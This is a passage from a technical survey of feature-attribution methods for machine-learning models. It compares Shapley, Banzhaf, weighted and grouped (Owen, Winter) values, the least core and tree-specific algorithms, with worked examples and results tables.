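Thies and colleagues found that the MSR correction reliably improves estimates for single features. It can worsen them for interactions, because its variance grows roughly as nᵏ⁻¹ for interactions among k features. They recommend it mainly when there are fewer than 30 features. They also use the same coalitions to fit the trees and to correct them, so their variance bound does not strictly apply. EASE avoids this problem by keeping the two steps separate.

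Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP estimated interactions with lower errors than two leading methods, ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ. These results don't show how much ProxySHAP would improve on Kernel Banzhaf for single-feature scores.

### Exact values for tree ensembles

Tree ensembles can be explained without a proxy. *Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value* (Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for Banzhaf values that takes time proportional to TL + n, where T is the number of trees and L the largest number of leaves in a tree. No algorithm can be faster by more than a constant factor, since reading the trees takes that long. The standard Shapley algorithm at the time took time proportional to TLD² + n, where D is the depth of the trees. The paper's 2021 preprint also reduced the Shapley running time to TLD + n.

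When a tree splits on a masked feature, these algorithms follow both branches and weight each by its share of the training data. As they descend to a leaf, they track the leaf's average weight over all coalitions. Shapley weights depend on coalition size, so the algorithm needs a separate number for each size, whereas for Banzhaf values it needs only one number, which it multiplies by a single factor for each new feature.

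The preprint compared running times on four datasets, using both boosted ensembles and single deep trees. For Shapley values, the table gives the running time of the fastest of the preprint's three programs in each case. The last column gives the average number of swaps needed to turn the Shapley ranking of the top ten features into the Banzhaf ranking.

| Model | Maximum depth | Banzhaf | Shapley | Swaps in top ten |
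|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing, boosted | 6 | 0.48 s | 0.56 s | 1.05 |
| NHANES, boosted | 4 | 50 s | 1 min 28 s | 0.34 |
| Health insurance, boosted | 4 | 24 s | 35 s | 0.73 |
| Flights, boosted | 10 | 13 min | 48 min | 3.08 |
| Boston housing, single tree | 10 | 0.41 s | 0.41 s | 1.73 |
| NHANES, single tree | 40 | 3.6 s | 35 s | 4.33 |
| Health insurance, single tree | 60 | 4 min 55 s | 23 min | 6.79 |
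| Flights, single tree | 100 | 14 min | 5 h 9 min | 6.39 |

Banzhaf's advantage is small for shallow trees and large for deep ones. The Banzhaf and Shapley rankings also differ more for deep trees. Karczmarz and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to rounding errors in the Shapley programs. They built an artificial tree in which only one feature matters, so the correct scores were known. At a depth of about 50, rounding errors swamped the Shapley scores, while the Banzhaf errors stayed negligible. Even for the boosted NHANES model, with a depth of only 4, different Shapley programs disagreed on the order of the top ten features.

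Rounding may not be the whole explanation. Deep trees can contain interactions among many features, and these interactions count in full under Shapley but hardly at all under Banzhaf. The experiments don't separate this effect from rounding error, but repeating the Shapley calculation with higher numerical precision would.

These algorithms estimate the effect of masking from the training data stored in the tree. Replacing masked features with values from a background dataset is more accurate but used to be much slower. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) introduced WOODELF, an algorithm that handles both approaches and computes both Shapley and Banzhaf values.

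WOODELF turns each path through a tree into conditions on which features are known. In the paper's example, a leaf with output 4 requires age below 55, sugar of at least 75 and cholesterol below 210. The person whose prediction is being explained has values of 35, 60 and 200, and the background row has 60, 80 and 180. Only the person's age is below 55, so age must be known to reach the leaf. Only the background sugar value is at least 75, so sugar must be masked. Both cholesterol values are below 210, so cholesterol adds no condition. The leaf therefore adds 2 to the score for age and subtracts 2 from the score for sugar, under both Shapley and Banzhaf.

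At each leaf, WOODELF counts how many background rows share each pattern of passed and failed tests, and reuses those counts for every person. Its running time then grows with the number of people plus the number of background rows. Comparing every person with every background row would make it grow with the product of the two, which would take far too long on large datasets.

WOODELF computed all the Shapley values for a network-intrusion dataset in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method. The dataset had about 3 million rows to explain and 5 million background rows. Nadel and Wettenstein timed only Shapley calculations, but Banzhaf values should take about as long because only the formula for each leaf changes. The same is true of other semivalues, since the method relies only on linearity.

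The method scales poorly with tree depth D because one step takes time proportional to 3ᴰ, which is 729 at depth 6 but about 3.5 billion at depth 20. Nadel and Wettenstein acknowledge that older methods may be faster for very deep trees or small datasets. A follow-up, *WOODELF-HD* (2026), targets deep trees.

*TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) gives another algorithm, whose running time is proportional to the number of leaves. It computes how fast a tree's expected output changes as each feature becomes more likely to be known. When every feature is known with probability p, these rates of change are the weighted Banzhaf values, and p = 1/2 gives the ordinary Banzhaf values.

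Scores for trees are also linear in the leaf outputs, so one can check how much the scores depend on the training data. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, calculate how far each score could move if a few examples with unknown labels were added to the training data while the splits stayed the same. Their method also works for Banzhaf values if the coefficients are changed.

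### Software

The Python package woodelf computes Shapley values, Banzhaf values and pairwise interactions for tree ensembles, on CPUs or GPUs. The widely used SHAP package has a tree explainer for Shapley values, but Nadel and Wettenstein note that it uses only the first 100 rows of a background dataset. For black-box models, the Python package shapiq computes Banzhaf values, Shapley values and interaction scores, and Liu and colleagues have published their code for Kernel Banzhaf.

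Approximation is unnecessary when there are few features. Fifteen features have 32,768 coalitions, which many tabular models can process in seconds, and those outputs are enough to compute every semivalue exactly.

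## Do other weights rank features better than Shapley weights?

Different semivalues can rank the same features differently, and the axioms do not determine which ranking is better. Kwon and Zou argue that Shapley's ranking is often not the best. Coalitions of some sizes are more informative about a feature than others, but the Shapley value gives every size the same total weight. Their method, WeightedSHAP (NeurIPS 2022), chooses weights by testing the rankings that different weights produce.

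### How to score a ranking

Most tests of a feature ranking reveal or mask the features in ranked order and record the model's output at each step. Insertion, also called inclusion AUC, starts with everything masked, reveals the features from the top down, and averages the outputs. Deletion starts from the full input and masks the features in the same order. If the ranking puts the features that raise the output first, insertion is high and deletion is low.

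Kwon and Zou use a third measure, AUP (the area under the prediction recovery error curve). It adds up the distance between the output and the full prediction after each feature is revealed, so lower is better. For AUP, they rank features by the absolute value of their scores.

In the running example, the three measures give:

| Order | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | AUP (lower is better) |
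|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (Shapley) | 13.75 | 13 | 69 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 (Banzhaf) | 13 | 13.75 | 72 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 11.25 | 9.5 | 79 |

Shapley's order is slightly better than Banzhaf's on all three. But after one or two features, the output is 7 under Banzhaf's order and 0 under Shapley's, and Shapley's only goes ahead at the third feature. Banzhaf's order is therefore better for showing an applicant just two features.

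The last order is by far the best at deletion, because masking feature 1 removes the 24 and masking feature 4 removes the remaining 7, but it is the worst at insertion. No semivalue can produce this order, since semivalues always give features 1 to 3 equal scores. The two measures also conflicted in the decision-tree experiments of *TreeGrad-Ranker*, where the Beta Shapley value with the best insertion often did not have the best deletion.

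Ranking features by a semivalue may not maximise insertion, because semivalues and insertion depend on different coalitions. Bubboloni and Moretti (2026) show in *Comparison games and ranking of players* that a semivalue ranks features in the same order as a weighted average of the outputs of the coalitions that contain them. For the Banzhaf value, this is the plain average, which is 10 for feature 4 and 9.5 for each of features 1 to 3. Insertion uses only four coalitions, one for each step down the ranking.

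### Why coalition size might matter

Kwon and Zou support their argument with linear models, normally distributed features and conditional masking, which averages the output over data that match the known features. One example has 100 features, and every pair has a correlation of 0.6. The outcome depends on 20 of them, with coefficients that fall from 1 to 0.81, and the other 80 have no direct effect.

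Suppose the model has learned these coefficients exactly. Because the features are correlated, any one of them reveals a lot about the rest. Adding an ignored feature with value x to the empty coalition changes the output by 10.9x, while adding the most important feature with the same value changes it by 11.3x. Small coalitions therefore barely separate useful features from useless ones. Leave-one-out separates them clearly, because an ignored feature adds nothing when the other 99 are known. The Shapley value gives coalitions of 99 features a total weight of 1%.

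On 100 test inputs, leave-one-out had a better (lower) mean AUP than Shapley, 1.49 against 1.65. But it was harder to estimate, with an error of 9.23 against 6.16, so Kwon and Zou recommend mixing coalition sizes rather than using only the largest, as leave-one-out does.

They also give an example with two features, where leave-one-out always has the best AUP. If feature 1 comes first, the AUP is the error when only feature 1 is known, which equals the size of feature 2's leave-one-out score. For the model 1.5x₁ + x₂, with a correlation of 0.6 between the features and an input of x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 2, the prediction is 0.5. Feature 1 alone gives −2.1 and feature 2 alone gives 3.8, so feature 1 has the smaller error and should come first. The Shapley scores are −2.7 and 3.2, which put feature 2 first.

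For this model, Shapley values rank the wrong feature first for about 9% of inputs, or 2.5% if the correlation is 0.2. These mistakes matter less than they seem to, because in every such case revealing either feature alone gives a worse prediction than revealing neither. Here the baseline prediction of 0 is off by 0.5, while the predictions from either feature alone are off by 2.6 and 3.3.

Both examples depend on conditional masking. If the analyst instead fills in masked features independently of the known ones, each feature of a linear model adds the same amount to every coalition. All semivalues then agree by the dummy axiom, so other weights can't improve the ranking. In nonlinear models, interactions can make a feature's contribution depend on coalition size under any kind of masking, as they do in the running example.

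### Choosing weights for each input

WeightedSHAP works in four steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the model's output from any subset of the features. This supplies v(S).
2. Estimate each feature's average marginal contribution at each coalition size by adding features in random order.
3. Combine these averages under each set of candidate weights. The candidates are the empty coalition alone, leave-one-out, and ten Beta Shapley values, one of which is the Shapley value. (Kwon and Zou count 13 candidates, but their list has 12.)
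4. Rank the features under each candidate, and keep the one with the lowest AUP for this input.

On a fraud dataset, the selection took only 0.18 seconds per input, after 20.7 seconds for the estimates. In the 100-feature example, it lowered the mean AUP to 0.77, about half the value for Shapley or leave-one-out.

Kwon and Zou then tested WeightedSHAP on boosted trees, using four regression and eight classification datasets. They tripled the number of features in each real dataset by adding columns that were correlated with the originals but had no direct effect on the outcome. They say this resembles data found in practice and did not affect the main result. WeightedSHAP recovered the predictions faster than Shapley values throughout.

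That result was certain in advance, at least for AUP. As Kwon and Zou point out, the Shapley value is one of the candidates, so the selected weights can never do worse than it. Picking the best of a dozen random shuffles of the features for each input would also beat a single shuffle. On the real datasets, they did not compare WeightedSHAP with one alternative set of weights used for every input, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better weights and how much from choosing weights separately for each input.

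Tests against the true outcomes are more independent, because WeightedSHAP does not use those outcomes to select its weights. On the airfoil dataset, its top 10 features gave a mean squared error of 0.53, which Kwon and Zou say Shapley's ranking never reached. If that is literally true, those 10 features predicted the outcome better than all 15, since every ranking gives the same error once all 15 are revealed. The same applies to the fraud dataset, where WeightedSHAP reached an AUC of 0.995 with 14 features and Shapley was always lower. Because a subset can beat the full model on these tests, they measure something other than how well a ranking explains the model.

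The same neural network supplies both the scores and the partial predictions used to test them, so the network's errors can make a ranking look better than it is. Kwon and Zou also tried replacing masked features with their averages. This needs no such network but can create unrealistic inputs, and the output may then change for that reason rather than because the masked feature was important. They chose new weights for this test and for a deletion test, and WeightedSHAP again did better in most settings.

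Choosing weights separately for each input also makes scores hard to compare. Suppose features 1 to 3 jointly add 24 for each of two applicants, but one applicant's scores use Shapley weights and the other's use leave-one-out. Feature 1 then scores 8 for the first applicant and 24 for the second, even though the three features add the same amount for both. Averaging such scores over a dataset mixes different scales.

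The selection also breaks linearity, because the weights depend on v. Kwon and Zou say their scores satisfy every Shapley axiom except efficiency, but this is true only for fixed weights. An analyst could restore linearity by choosing one set of weights on separate data and using it for every input, but would lose the guarantee that no input does worse than under Shapley.

Kwon and Zou reply that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution and that no single method does best at both inclusion and exclusion, so users should optimise whatever matters for their task. This argument is convincing when the task resembles the measure. A doctor deciding which five tests to order first wants the prediction to settle quickly as results come in, which is close to what AUP measures. An applicant who wants to know why a lender refused a loan has no comparable task, so a lower AUP is weak evidence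 that the explanation is better.

### Dropping linearity as well

A 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues gives more direct evidence about fixed weights. They measured insertion scores for the Banzhaf value and ten Beta Shapley values, including Shapley, on boosted trees for 12 datasets, using 100 inputs from each. The Banzhaf value beat all ten on eight datasets, so it beat Shapley on at least those eight. Many margins were small, such as 24.53 against 24.21 on the jannis dataset, but the scores on letter recognition were 1.85 against 1.44.

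Li and colleagues argue that any semivalue may rank features badly if v is far from additive, because the semivalue's ranking is the best possible insertion order for an additive approximation of v, not for v itself. The approximation is fitted by least squares, with weights that depend on coalition size.

Adding value functions together can also make Shapley's ranking worse. Using random search, Li and colleagues almost immediately found two four-player games in which Shapley's order is the best possible for insertion, but in the sum of the two games it is the worst possible. The outputs along Shapley's order total −30 in the summed game, compared with 0 for the best order. However, the values in this example change more abruptly than a typical model's output would.

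Their alternative keeps the additive fit but replaces squared errors with errors raised to a power p. With p = 2 and equal weights this gives the Banzhaf value. A larger p puts more emphasis on the worst errors, and p = ∞ minimises the largest one. In the running example, features 1 to 3 each score

24 / (2 + 2^(1/(p − 1))),

which is 6 for p = 2, about 7.5 for p = 5 and 8 for p = ∞. Feature 4 always scores 7, so the ranking switches at a p of about 2.9. The Banzhaf fit is furthest off when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and a larger p corrects this by raising their scores.

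For every p above 1, these rules satisfy symmetry, positivity and consistency, but not efficiency. With more than two features, they are linear only when p = 2.

Li and colleagues tested five of these rules and a version of the least core, which also drops linearity. On ten of the 12 datasets, the best insertion score came from one of these six. The rule with p = 5 beat both the Banzhaf value and the best Beta Shapley value on eight datasets, scoring 27.27 on jannis, but it lost on the other four. No single rule was best on every dataset. Users would again have to choose p by testing, with the same risk of fitting it to the measure.

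*TreeGrad-Ranker* optimises an objective closely related to insertion and deletion. It searches for a set of features that gives a high output while the remaining features give a low output. The algorithm treats each feature as known with its own probability, starting at 1/2, and repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to improve the objective. A feature's score is the rate at which the objective improves as that feature's probability rises, averaged over the steps.

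The first step gives the Banzhaf values, which are 6, 6, 6 and 7 in the running example. With the paper's settings (100 steps and a step size of 5), all the probabilities then rise to 1, and the rates stay at 12 for features 1 to 3 and 7 for feature 4. The final scores are 11.94 and 7, so features 1 to 3 now rank above feature 4. This rule satisfies the dummy axiom, symmetry and positivity, but not linearity or efficiency.

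The method clearly beat all the comparison methods on insertion, in tests on single decision trees for nine datasets with 200 inputs each. One comparison method chose the best Beta Shapley value for each input, much as WeightedSHAP does. The paper's abstract also claims a significant improvement on deletion, but its discussion of the results describes the method only as competitive there. Since the algorithm optimises something close to the test, the result shows that the optimisation works, but not that people would find the rankings more useful.

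The paper also proves a worst-case result for linear rules, similar to Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. With more than three features, there are always two sets of features for which no way of using the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing about which set better satisfies the objective. The result doesn't cover nonlinear rules, but they also have to summarise 2ⁿ outputs in n numbers.

### The least core and distracting features

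The least core sets a minimum total score for each coalition instead of averaging marginal contributions. Taking v(∅) as 0, the scores of all features must sum to v(N), and the scores of the features in each coalition S should sum to at least v(S). If no set of scores meets all these minimums, each coalition's total may fall short by up to ε, and the least core contains every set of scores that meets the relaxed minimums with the smallest possible ε.

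In the running example, ε is 0. Feature 4 must receive 7, but features 1 to 3 can divide the 24 in any way that gives none of them a negative score, such as 24, 0 and 0 or 8 each. The egalitarian least core picks the allocation with the smallest sum of squares, which is 8 each. Li and colleagues prove that this version keeps efficiency, symmetry, positivity and consistency, and loses only linearity. The egalitarian least core had the best insertion score on two of their 12 datasets.

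In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) argue for the least core when an image contains a "contextual distractor", a region that lowers the correct class's score when added to the rest of the image. The same region may raise the score when little else is visible.

Suppose that feature 4 in the running example still adds 7 to most coalitions, but subtracts 3 when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present. The prediction is now 21. Feature 4 scores 4.5 under Shapley and 5.75 under Banzhaf, because both average over many coalitions in which it helps. Under the least core, features 1 to 3 must together score at least 24 − ε, because their value without feature 4 is 24. All four scores sum to 21, so feature 4 can score at most ε − 3. It must also score at least 7 − ε, because its value alone is 7. The smallest ε that allows both is 5, which gives feature 4 a score of 2.

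Nagarajan and colleagues turn this argument into a general bound. They assume that the distractor's average contribution never rises as more of the image becomes visible. The excess at each coalition size is this average minus the distractor's contribution to the complete remaining image. The semivalue is then higher than the least-core score by at least the weighted average of these excesses, minus ε. In the example, the bound for Shapley is (3/4) × 10 − 5 = 2.5, which equals the difference between 4.5 and 2. Moving weight towards larger coalitions lowers the semivalue and so reduces the difference.

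To test this, they trained image classifiers on dogs, cats and birds, and put a red marker on every dog image and 30% of the cat images. They then divided images with the marker into 64 patches each and explained the cat score. The table gives the mean score of the marker patches for two types of network.

| Network | Least core | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.041 | 0.076 | 0.220 |
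| ViT-B/16 | −0.221 | 0.355 | 0.419 |

They also looked for natural distractors in ImageNet photographs. In one picture of a flagpole, adding the flag to much of the remaining image lowered the flagpole score from 9.87 to 7.05. Shapley still gave the flag a score of 3.76, compared with 1.77 under the least core. Over 354 distractors for ResNet-50, Shapley's average score was 2.34 and the least core's was 1.26, and Shapley gave the higher score in 82.5% of cases. For random regions that affected the prediction, the least core gave the higher average.

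Both experiments used regions selected because they helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones, so the results show that the difference occurs in real classifiers but not how often such regions occur. They also show that the least core gives distractors less credit, but not that it identifies the harm distractors do. In the modified example, the least core gives feature 4 a score of +2 although the feature lowers the prediction by 3. The feature's leave-one-out score, which needs only two model runs, is −3. Nagarajan and colleagues object that rules focused on large coalitions can miss a feature's real support in smaller ones.

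The least core is also difficult to compute because every coalition adds a constraint. With 64 patches there are about 18 billion billion coalitions, and the marker experiment sampled 6,400 of them. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) studies how this sampling and the choice among allocations affect the explanation. It reports that sampling can make harmful features harder to identify even when useful ones remain easy to find.

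Kera and colleagues propose a smooth approximation, the entropic least core, which always selects a single allocation. In games small enough to include every coalition, it identified distractors as accurately as the smallest-sum-of-squares rule and ranked them by harm more accurately.

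## What does the Owen value change when features come in groups?

Semivalues and the least core treat every feature as a separate player. But some features belong together, such as latitude and longitude, or the yes/no columns that record which region a worker lives in. In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to players in groups. His rule takes a value function and a grouping that puts each feature in exactly one group, and still gives every feature its own score.

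### Three equivalent definitions

The Owen value averages a feature's contributions over random orders, as the Shapley value does, but uses only orders that keep each group together. With m groups, the number of these orders is m!, the number of ways to order the groups, multiplied by the factorial of each group's size (Huettner and Sunder, 2012, *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit according to Shapley and Owen*).

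In the running example, the grouping {1, 2}, {3, 4} allows 2! × 2! × 2! = 8 of the 24 orders. In four of them, features 1 and 2 come first, so feature 3 completes the trio and is credited with the 24. In the other four, feature 3 is already present, so the 24 goes to whichever of features 1 and 2 arrives last. Feature 3 therefore has an Owen value of 24 × 4/8 = 12, and features 1 and 2 have 24 × 2/8 = 6 each. Feature 4 adds 7 in every order.

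A formula with two sums gives the same scores without listing orders. Alonso-Meijide, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2015), in *The Owen and Banzhaf-Owen values revisited*, write it as follows, in the present notation:

Owᵢ = Σ Σ ( r! (m − r − 1)! / m! ) · ( t! (p − t − 1)! / p! ) · ( v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T) ).

The size of feature i's group is p. The outer sum runs over all selections of r other groups, and Q contains every feature in the selected groups. The inner sum runs over all sets T of t other features from i's group. The first fraction is the probability that exactly the selected groups arrive before i's group, and the second is the probability that exactly the members of T arrive before i within it. The order of the groups is independent of the order inside them, so the product is the probability that i joins the coalition Q ∪ T.

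For feature 1, Q is either empty or {3, 4}, and T is either empty or {2}. Each of the four combinations has weight 1/4. Feature 1 adds 24 when Q = {3, 4} and T = {2}, and nothing otherwise, so its score is 6.

The third definition applies the Shapley value twice, first between groups and then within each group. For any subset T of feature i's group, let w(T) be the Shapley value the group would get if it contained only the features in T and each group counted as one player. The Owen value of i is its Shapley value in the game w, whose players are the features in its group.

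In the group {3, 4}, feature 3 alone produces nothing, but it adds 24 when the group {1, 2} is present, so w({3}) is half of 24, or 12. Feature 4 alone gives w({4}) = 7, and the whole group gives w({3, 4}) = 19. Each feature adds the same amount to w whether or not the other is present, so their scores are again 12 and 7.

This always matches the double sum. For a fixed T, the terms over all selections of other groups add up to w(T ∪ {i}) − w(T). The remaining weights are the Shapley weights for a game with p players, so the sum over T is the Shapley value of i in the game w.

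The Shapley value is efficient, so the scores inside a group sum to w of the whole group, which is the group's Shapley value when each group is treated as a single player. Here the totals are 12 for {1, 2} and 19 for {3, 4}. The ordinary Shapley value gives features 1 and 2 a total of 16. An analyst who needs only group totals can skip the split within groups and compute Shapley values for the groups directly.

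### Which axiom changes?

Owen proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies five axioms, which He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, list. Efficiency, the null player axiom and additivity (the part of linearity that concerns sums) carry over from the Shapley value. Two narrower conditions replace symmetry:

- Symmetry within groups: two features in the same group get equal scores if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither.
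- Symmetry between groups: two groups get equal totals if they make the same contribution to every combination of other whole groups.

Neither condition covers two features in different groups, so features 1 and 3 can score 6 and 12 under the grouping {1, 2}, {3, 4}. Naudot and colleagues note that the Owen value still satisfies a weaker condition called anonymity. If the analyst renames the features in both the value function and the grouping, every score stays with its feature.

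Dividends show why the axioms leave only one rule. As with the Shapley value, additivity lets the analyst treat each dividend separately, and the null player axiom reserves it for the features that produce it. If those features lie in several groups, the dividend appears only when all of these groups are present, so symmetry between groups and efficiency give each group an equal share. Symmetry within groups then divides each group's share equally among its members that help produce the dividend. He and colleagues give the resulting formula, which in the present notation is

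Owᵢ = Σ d(A) / ( g · a ), summed over all sets A that contain i,

where g is the number of groups that have a member in A, and a is the number of members of A in i's own group.

Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2007), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, showed that the Owen value can be characterized without additivity if a feature's score must depend only on its own marginal contributions. Young proved the same for the Shapley value, using symmetry where they use the two narrower symmetry conditions.

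The Owen value is easy to confuse with the two-step Shapley value, which also works between and within groups. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) give the formula for the two-step value in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*. Each feature gets its Shapley value in a game played by its own group alone, plus an equal share of the rest of the group's total. In the running example, the group {3, 4} has a total of 19. It produces 7 by itself, all from feature 4. The other 12 comes from its interaction with {1, 2}, and features 3 and 4 get 6 each. Feature 4 then scores 13, although it adds 7 to every coalition. If the model ignored feature 4, the feature would still score 6. Huettner and Sunder object to the two-step value for this reason.

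### One model, three groupings

| Grouping | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Group totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 6 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 12 and 19 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 24 and 7 |
| {1, 4}, {2, 3} | 12 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 and 12 |

Feature 4 scores 7 under all three groupings because its dividend involves no other feature. Under {1, 2, 3}, {4}, features 1, 2 and 3 are in the same group, so they share their dividend of 24 equally, as under Shapley. The other two groupings split these three features between two groups. Each group then gets 12, and the feature that is the only one of the three in its group keeps all 12.

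Grouping can change the scores only if an interaction includes features from different groups, with more from one group than from another. An interaction between two features never has this effect, because each feature gets half the dividend whether or not they share a group. So when a value function has no interactions among three or more features, the Owen and Shapley values agree under every grouping.

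This equal split between groups prevents duplicated information from raising or lowering the credit other features get. Fulop's (2024) master's thesis, *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, gives a dating app example in which two image features can substitute for each other. The Shapley value gives the image features 1/6 each and a third feature 2/3. With the image features in one group, the Owen value gives them 1/4 each and the third feature 1/2. These scores correspond to a model that outputs 1 when the third feature and at least one image feature are present. The third feature would also score 1/2 if there were only one image feature. Fulop finds the grouped scores closer to how the model works.

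This is persuasive when the two columns carry the same information. It is less persuasive in the running example, where features 1, 2 and 3 are all necessary and feature 3 scores twice as high as feature 1 only because the analyst grouped features 1 and 2.

### Groups inside groups

In 1989, Eyal Winter extended the Owen value to groups nested inside larger groups. His example was trade, with municipalities grouped into regions, regions into states, states into countries, and countries into free-trade areas. The extension, called the Winter value, averages a feature's contributions over the orders in which the members of every group, at every level, arrive consecutively. SHAP's partition explainer uses this nested form.

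Suppose the top level of the hierarchy separates {1, 2, 3} from {4}, and the level below separates {1, 2} from {3}. This again allows eight orders, two for the top-level groups times two for the subgroups times two for features 1 and 2. The dividend of 24 lies entirely inside {1, 2, 3}, so {1, 2} and {3} get 12 each, and features 1 and 2 then get 6 each. The scores are 6, 6, 12 and 7, whereas the top-level grouping alone would give 8, 8, 8 and 7.

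The group {1, 2, 3} gets 24 with or without the extra level. Fulop cites Winter's theorem that a group's total never depends on how the analyst subdivides it. Adding a level can therefore only move credit within the groups above it. The symmetry condition becomes narrower still, because it now compares only groups with the same parent group. In this hierarchy it guarantees equal totals for {1, 2} and {3}, but it does not guarantee equal credit for features 1 and 3.

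### Banzhaf weights for groups

Owen also defined a grouped version of the Banzhaf value, called the Banzhaf–Owen value, which replaces the two fractions in the double sum with 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ and 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. Each other group, and each other member of i's own group, is then present independently with probability 1/2.

A feature's share of a dividend halves for each other group involved and again for each other member of its own group involved. With groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, features 1 and 2 each get a quarter of the 24, and feature 3 gets half. The scores are 6, 6, 12 and 7, which match the Owen values and sum to 31. Halving and equal sharing coincide here because the dividend involves only two groups and at most two features in each. With groups {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the scores equal the ordinary Banzhaf scores, which sum to only 25. The rule therefore violates efficiency in general, and it treats features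 in different groups unequally.

Alonso-Meijide and colleagues characterise the Owen and Banzhaf–Owen values with parallel sets of axioms. Both rules share two conditions:

- If a feature leaves its group to stand alone, the effect on another member's score equals the effect on its own score if the other member had left instead.
- If two features in a group merge, no score outside the group changes.

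The Owen value is the only rule that satisfies these conditions, is efficient, and equals the Shapley value when every feature is its own group. The Banzhaf–Owen value is characterized in the same way, with two changes. It equals the Banzhaf value when every feature is its own group, and it satisfies 2-efficiency within groups instead of efficiency, which means that merging two features from the same group produces a feature that has a score equal to the sum of theirs.

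The Banzhaf–Owen value also loses the group-total property, since merging three features can change their total Banzhaf score. Groups with equal roles can get different totals. Suppose a model adds 24 only when all four features are present. Neither {1, 2, 3} nor {4} produces anything without the other, yet features 1 to 3 get 3 each, for a total of 9, while feature 4 gets 12. Using Banzhaf weights between groups and Shapley weights within them fixes this, since the members then divide their group's whole Banzhaf score. Here, features 1 to 3 get 4 each.

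### What does it cost to compute?

The Owen value usually needs fewer coalitions than the Shapley value, because it never uses one that splits two groups at once. In the running example, the grouping {1, 2}, {3, 4} rules out {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, which leaves 12 of the 16. The saving grows quickly with the number of features:

| Grouping of 20 features | Coalitions needed for all scores |
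|---|---|
| 20 groups of 1 (Shapley) | 1,048,576 |
| 10 groups of 2 | 11,264 |
| 5 groups of 4 | 1,152 |
| 4 groups of 5 | 976 |
| 2 groups of 10 | 4,092 |
| 1 group of 20 (Shapley) | 1,048,576 |

Kotsiopoulos and colleagues put the complexity of computing a feature's Owen value at the order of 2ᵐ⁺ᵖ, where m is the number of groups and p is the number of features in its own group, because the calculation combines every selection of groups with every subset of that group. This can still be too much to compute. In their example of 200 features in 30 groups, even the group totals require evaluating 2³⁰ coalitions, about a billion.

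They therefore propose a Monte Carlo estimator for the version in which masked features take values from background data regardless of the known ones. For feature i, it repeats the following steps K times:

1. Take a row from the background data.
2. Draw a random selection of the other groups. For the Owen value, the number of groups is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m − 1.
3. Draw a random set of the other members of i's group in the same way.
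4. Treat the features from steps 2 and 3 as known and fill in the masked ones from the background row. Run the model once with i known and once with i masked, and record the difference.

The average difference is the estimate. For the Banzhaf–Owen value, fair coin flips replace the draws in steps 2 and 3.

The estimator draws a new background row with each coalition, so K draws take 2K model runs per feature. Averaging over K background rows for each of K coalitions would take on the order of K² runs. The typical error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many runs. In the running example, where masking means setting a feature to 0, the grouping {1, 2}, {3, 4} gives feature 3 a difference of 24 half the time and 0 otherwise. With K = 100, its estimate of 12 has a standard error of 1.2.

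Because the method samples separately for each feature, the estimates may not sum exactly to the prediction. An alternative based on the order definition avoids this by drawing one allowed order and one background row, revealing all the features in that order, and crediting each with the change in output. Each draw takes n + 1 runs and covers every feature. The changes sum to the prediction minus the output for the background row, so their averages sum exactly to the prediction minus the average output over the rows used.

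Tree ensembles allow another shortcut. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, point out that a feature a tree never splits on is a null player for that tree under this kind of masking, so the analyst can explain each tree using only the features in it and add the results. Trees in the CatBoost library use the same test across each level, so the number of features in a tree is at most its depth, which is rarely above 15.

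### Splitting explained variance

Regression analysts often want to know how much each variable contributes to R², the fraction of the variance in the outcome that a model explains. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) notes that a substantial share of the literature uses Shapley values for this, explicitly or implicitly. The players are the variables, and v(S) is the R² of a regression refitted with only the variables in S. The scores therefore describe the model's fit to a whole dataset instead of a single prediction.

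Huettner and Sunder recommend the Owen value when variables come in groups, such as experience and experience squared in a regression. They analysed the hourly wages of 850 German men with a regression that had an R² of 0.501. The table shows each group's share of that R².

| Group | Columns | Share of R² |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling, cognitive test score and their product | 3 | 33.2% |
| Region | 14 | 16.2% |
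| Firm size | 3 | 14.7% |
| Years in the current job, and its square | 2 | 14.3% |
| Work experience, and its square | 2 | 11.0% |
| Industry | 6 | 5.5% |
| Married | 1 | 5.0% |

Within the top group, schooling accounts for 21.9 percentage points, the product for 8.3 and the test score for 3.0. Huettner and Sunder resampled the data to estimate a 90% interval for the whole group's share of the variance in log wages. The interval runs from 14% to 20% and does not overlap with any other group's.

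Grouping makes the comparison between region and marital status meaningful, even though region has 14 columns and marital status has one. If two groups improve the fit equally when added to every combination of other whole groups, they get the same total however many columns each has. Grouping also makes the calculation feasible. Shapley values for all 31 columns would require R² for about 2.1 billion regressions. Huettner and Sunder did not split region, firm size or industry into individual columns, so their scores depend on only 768 regressions. They report that the calculation took 0.4 seconds.

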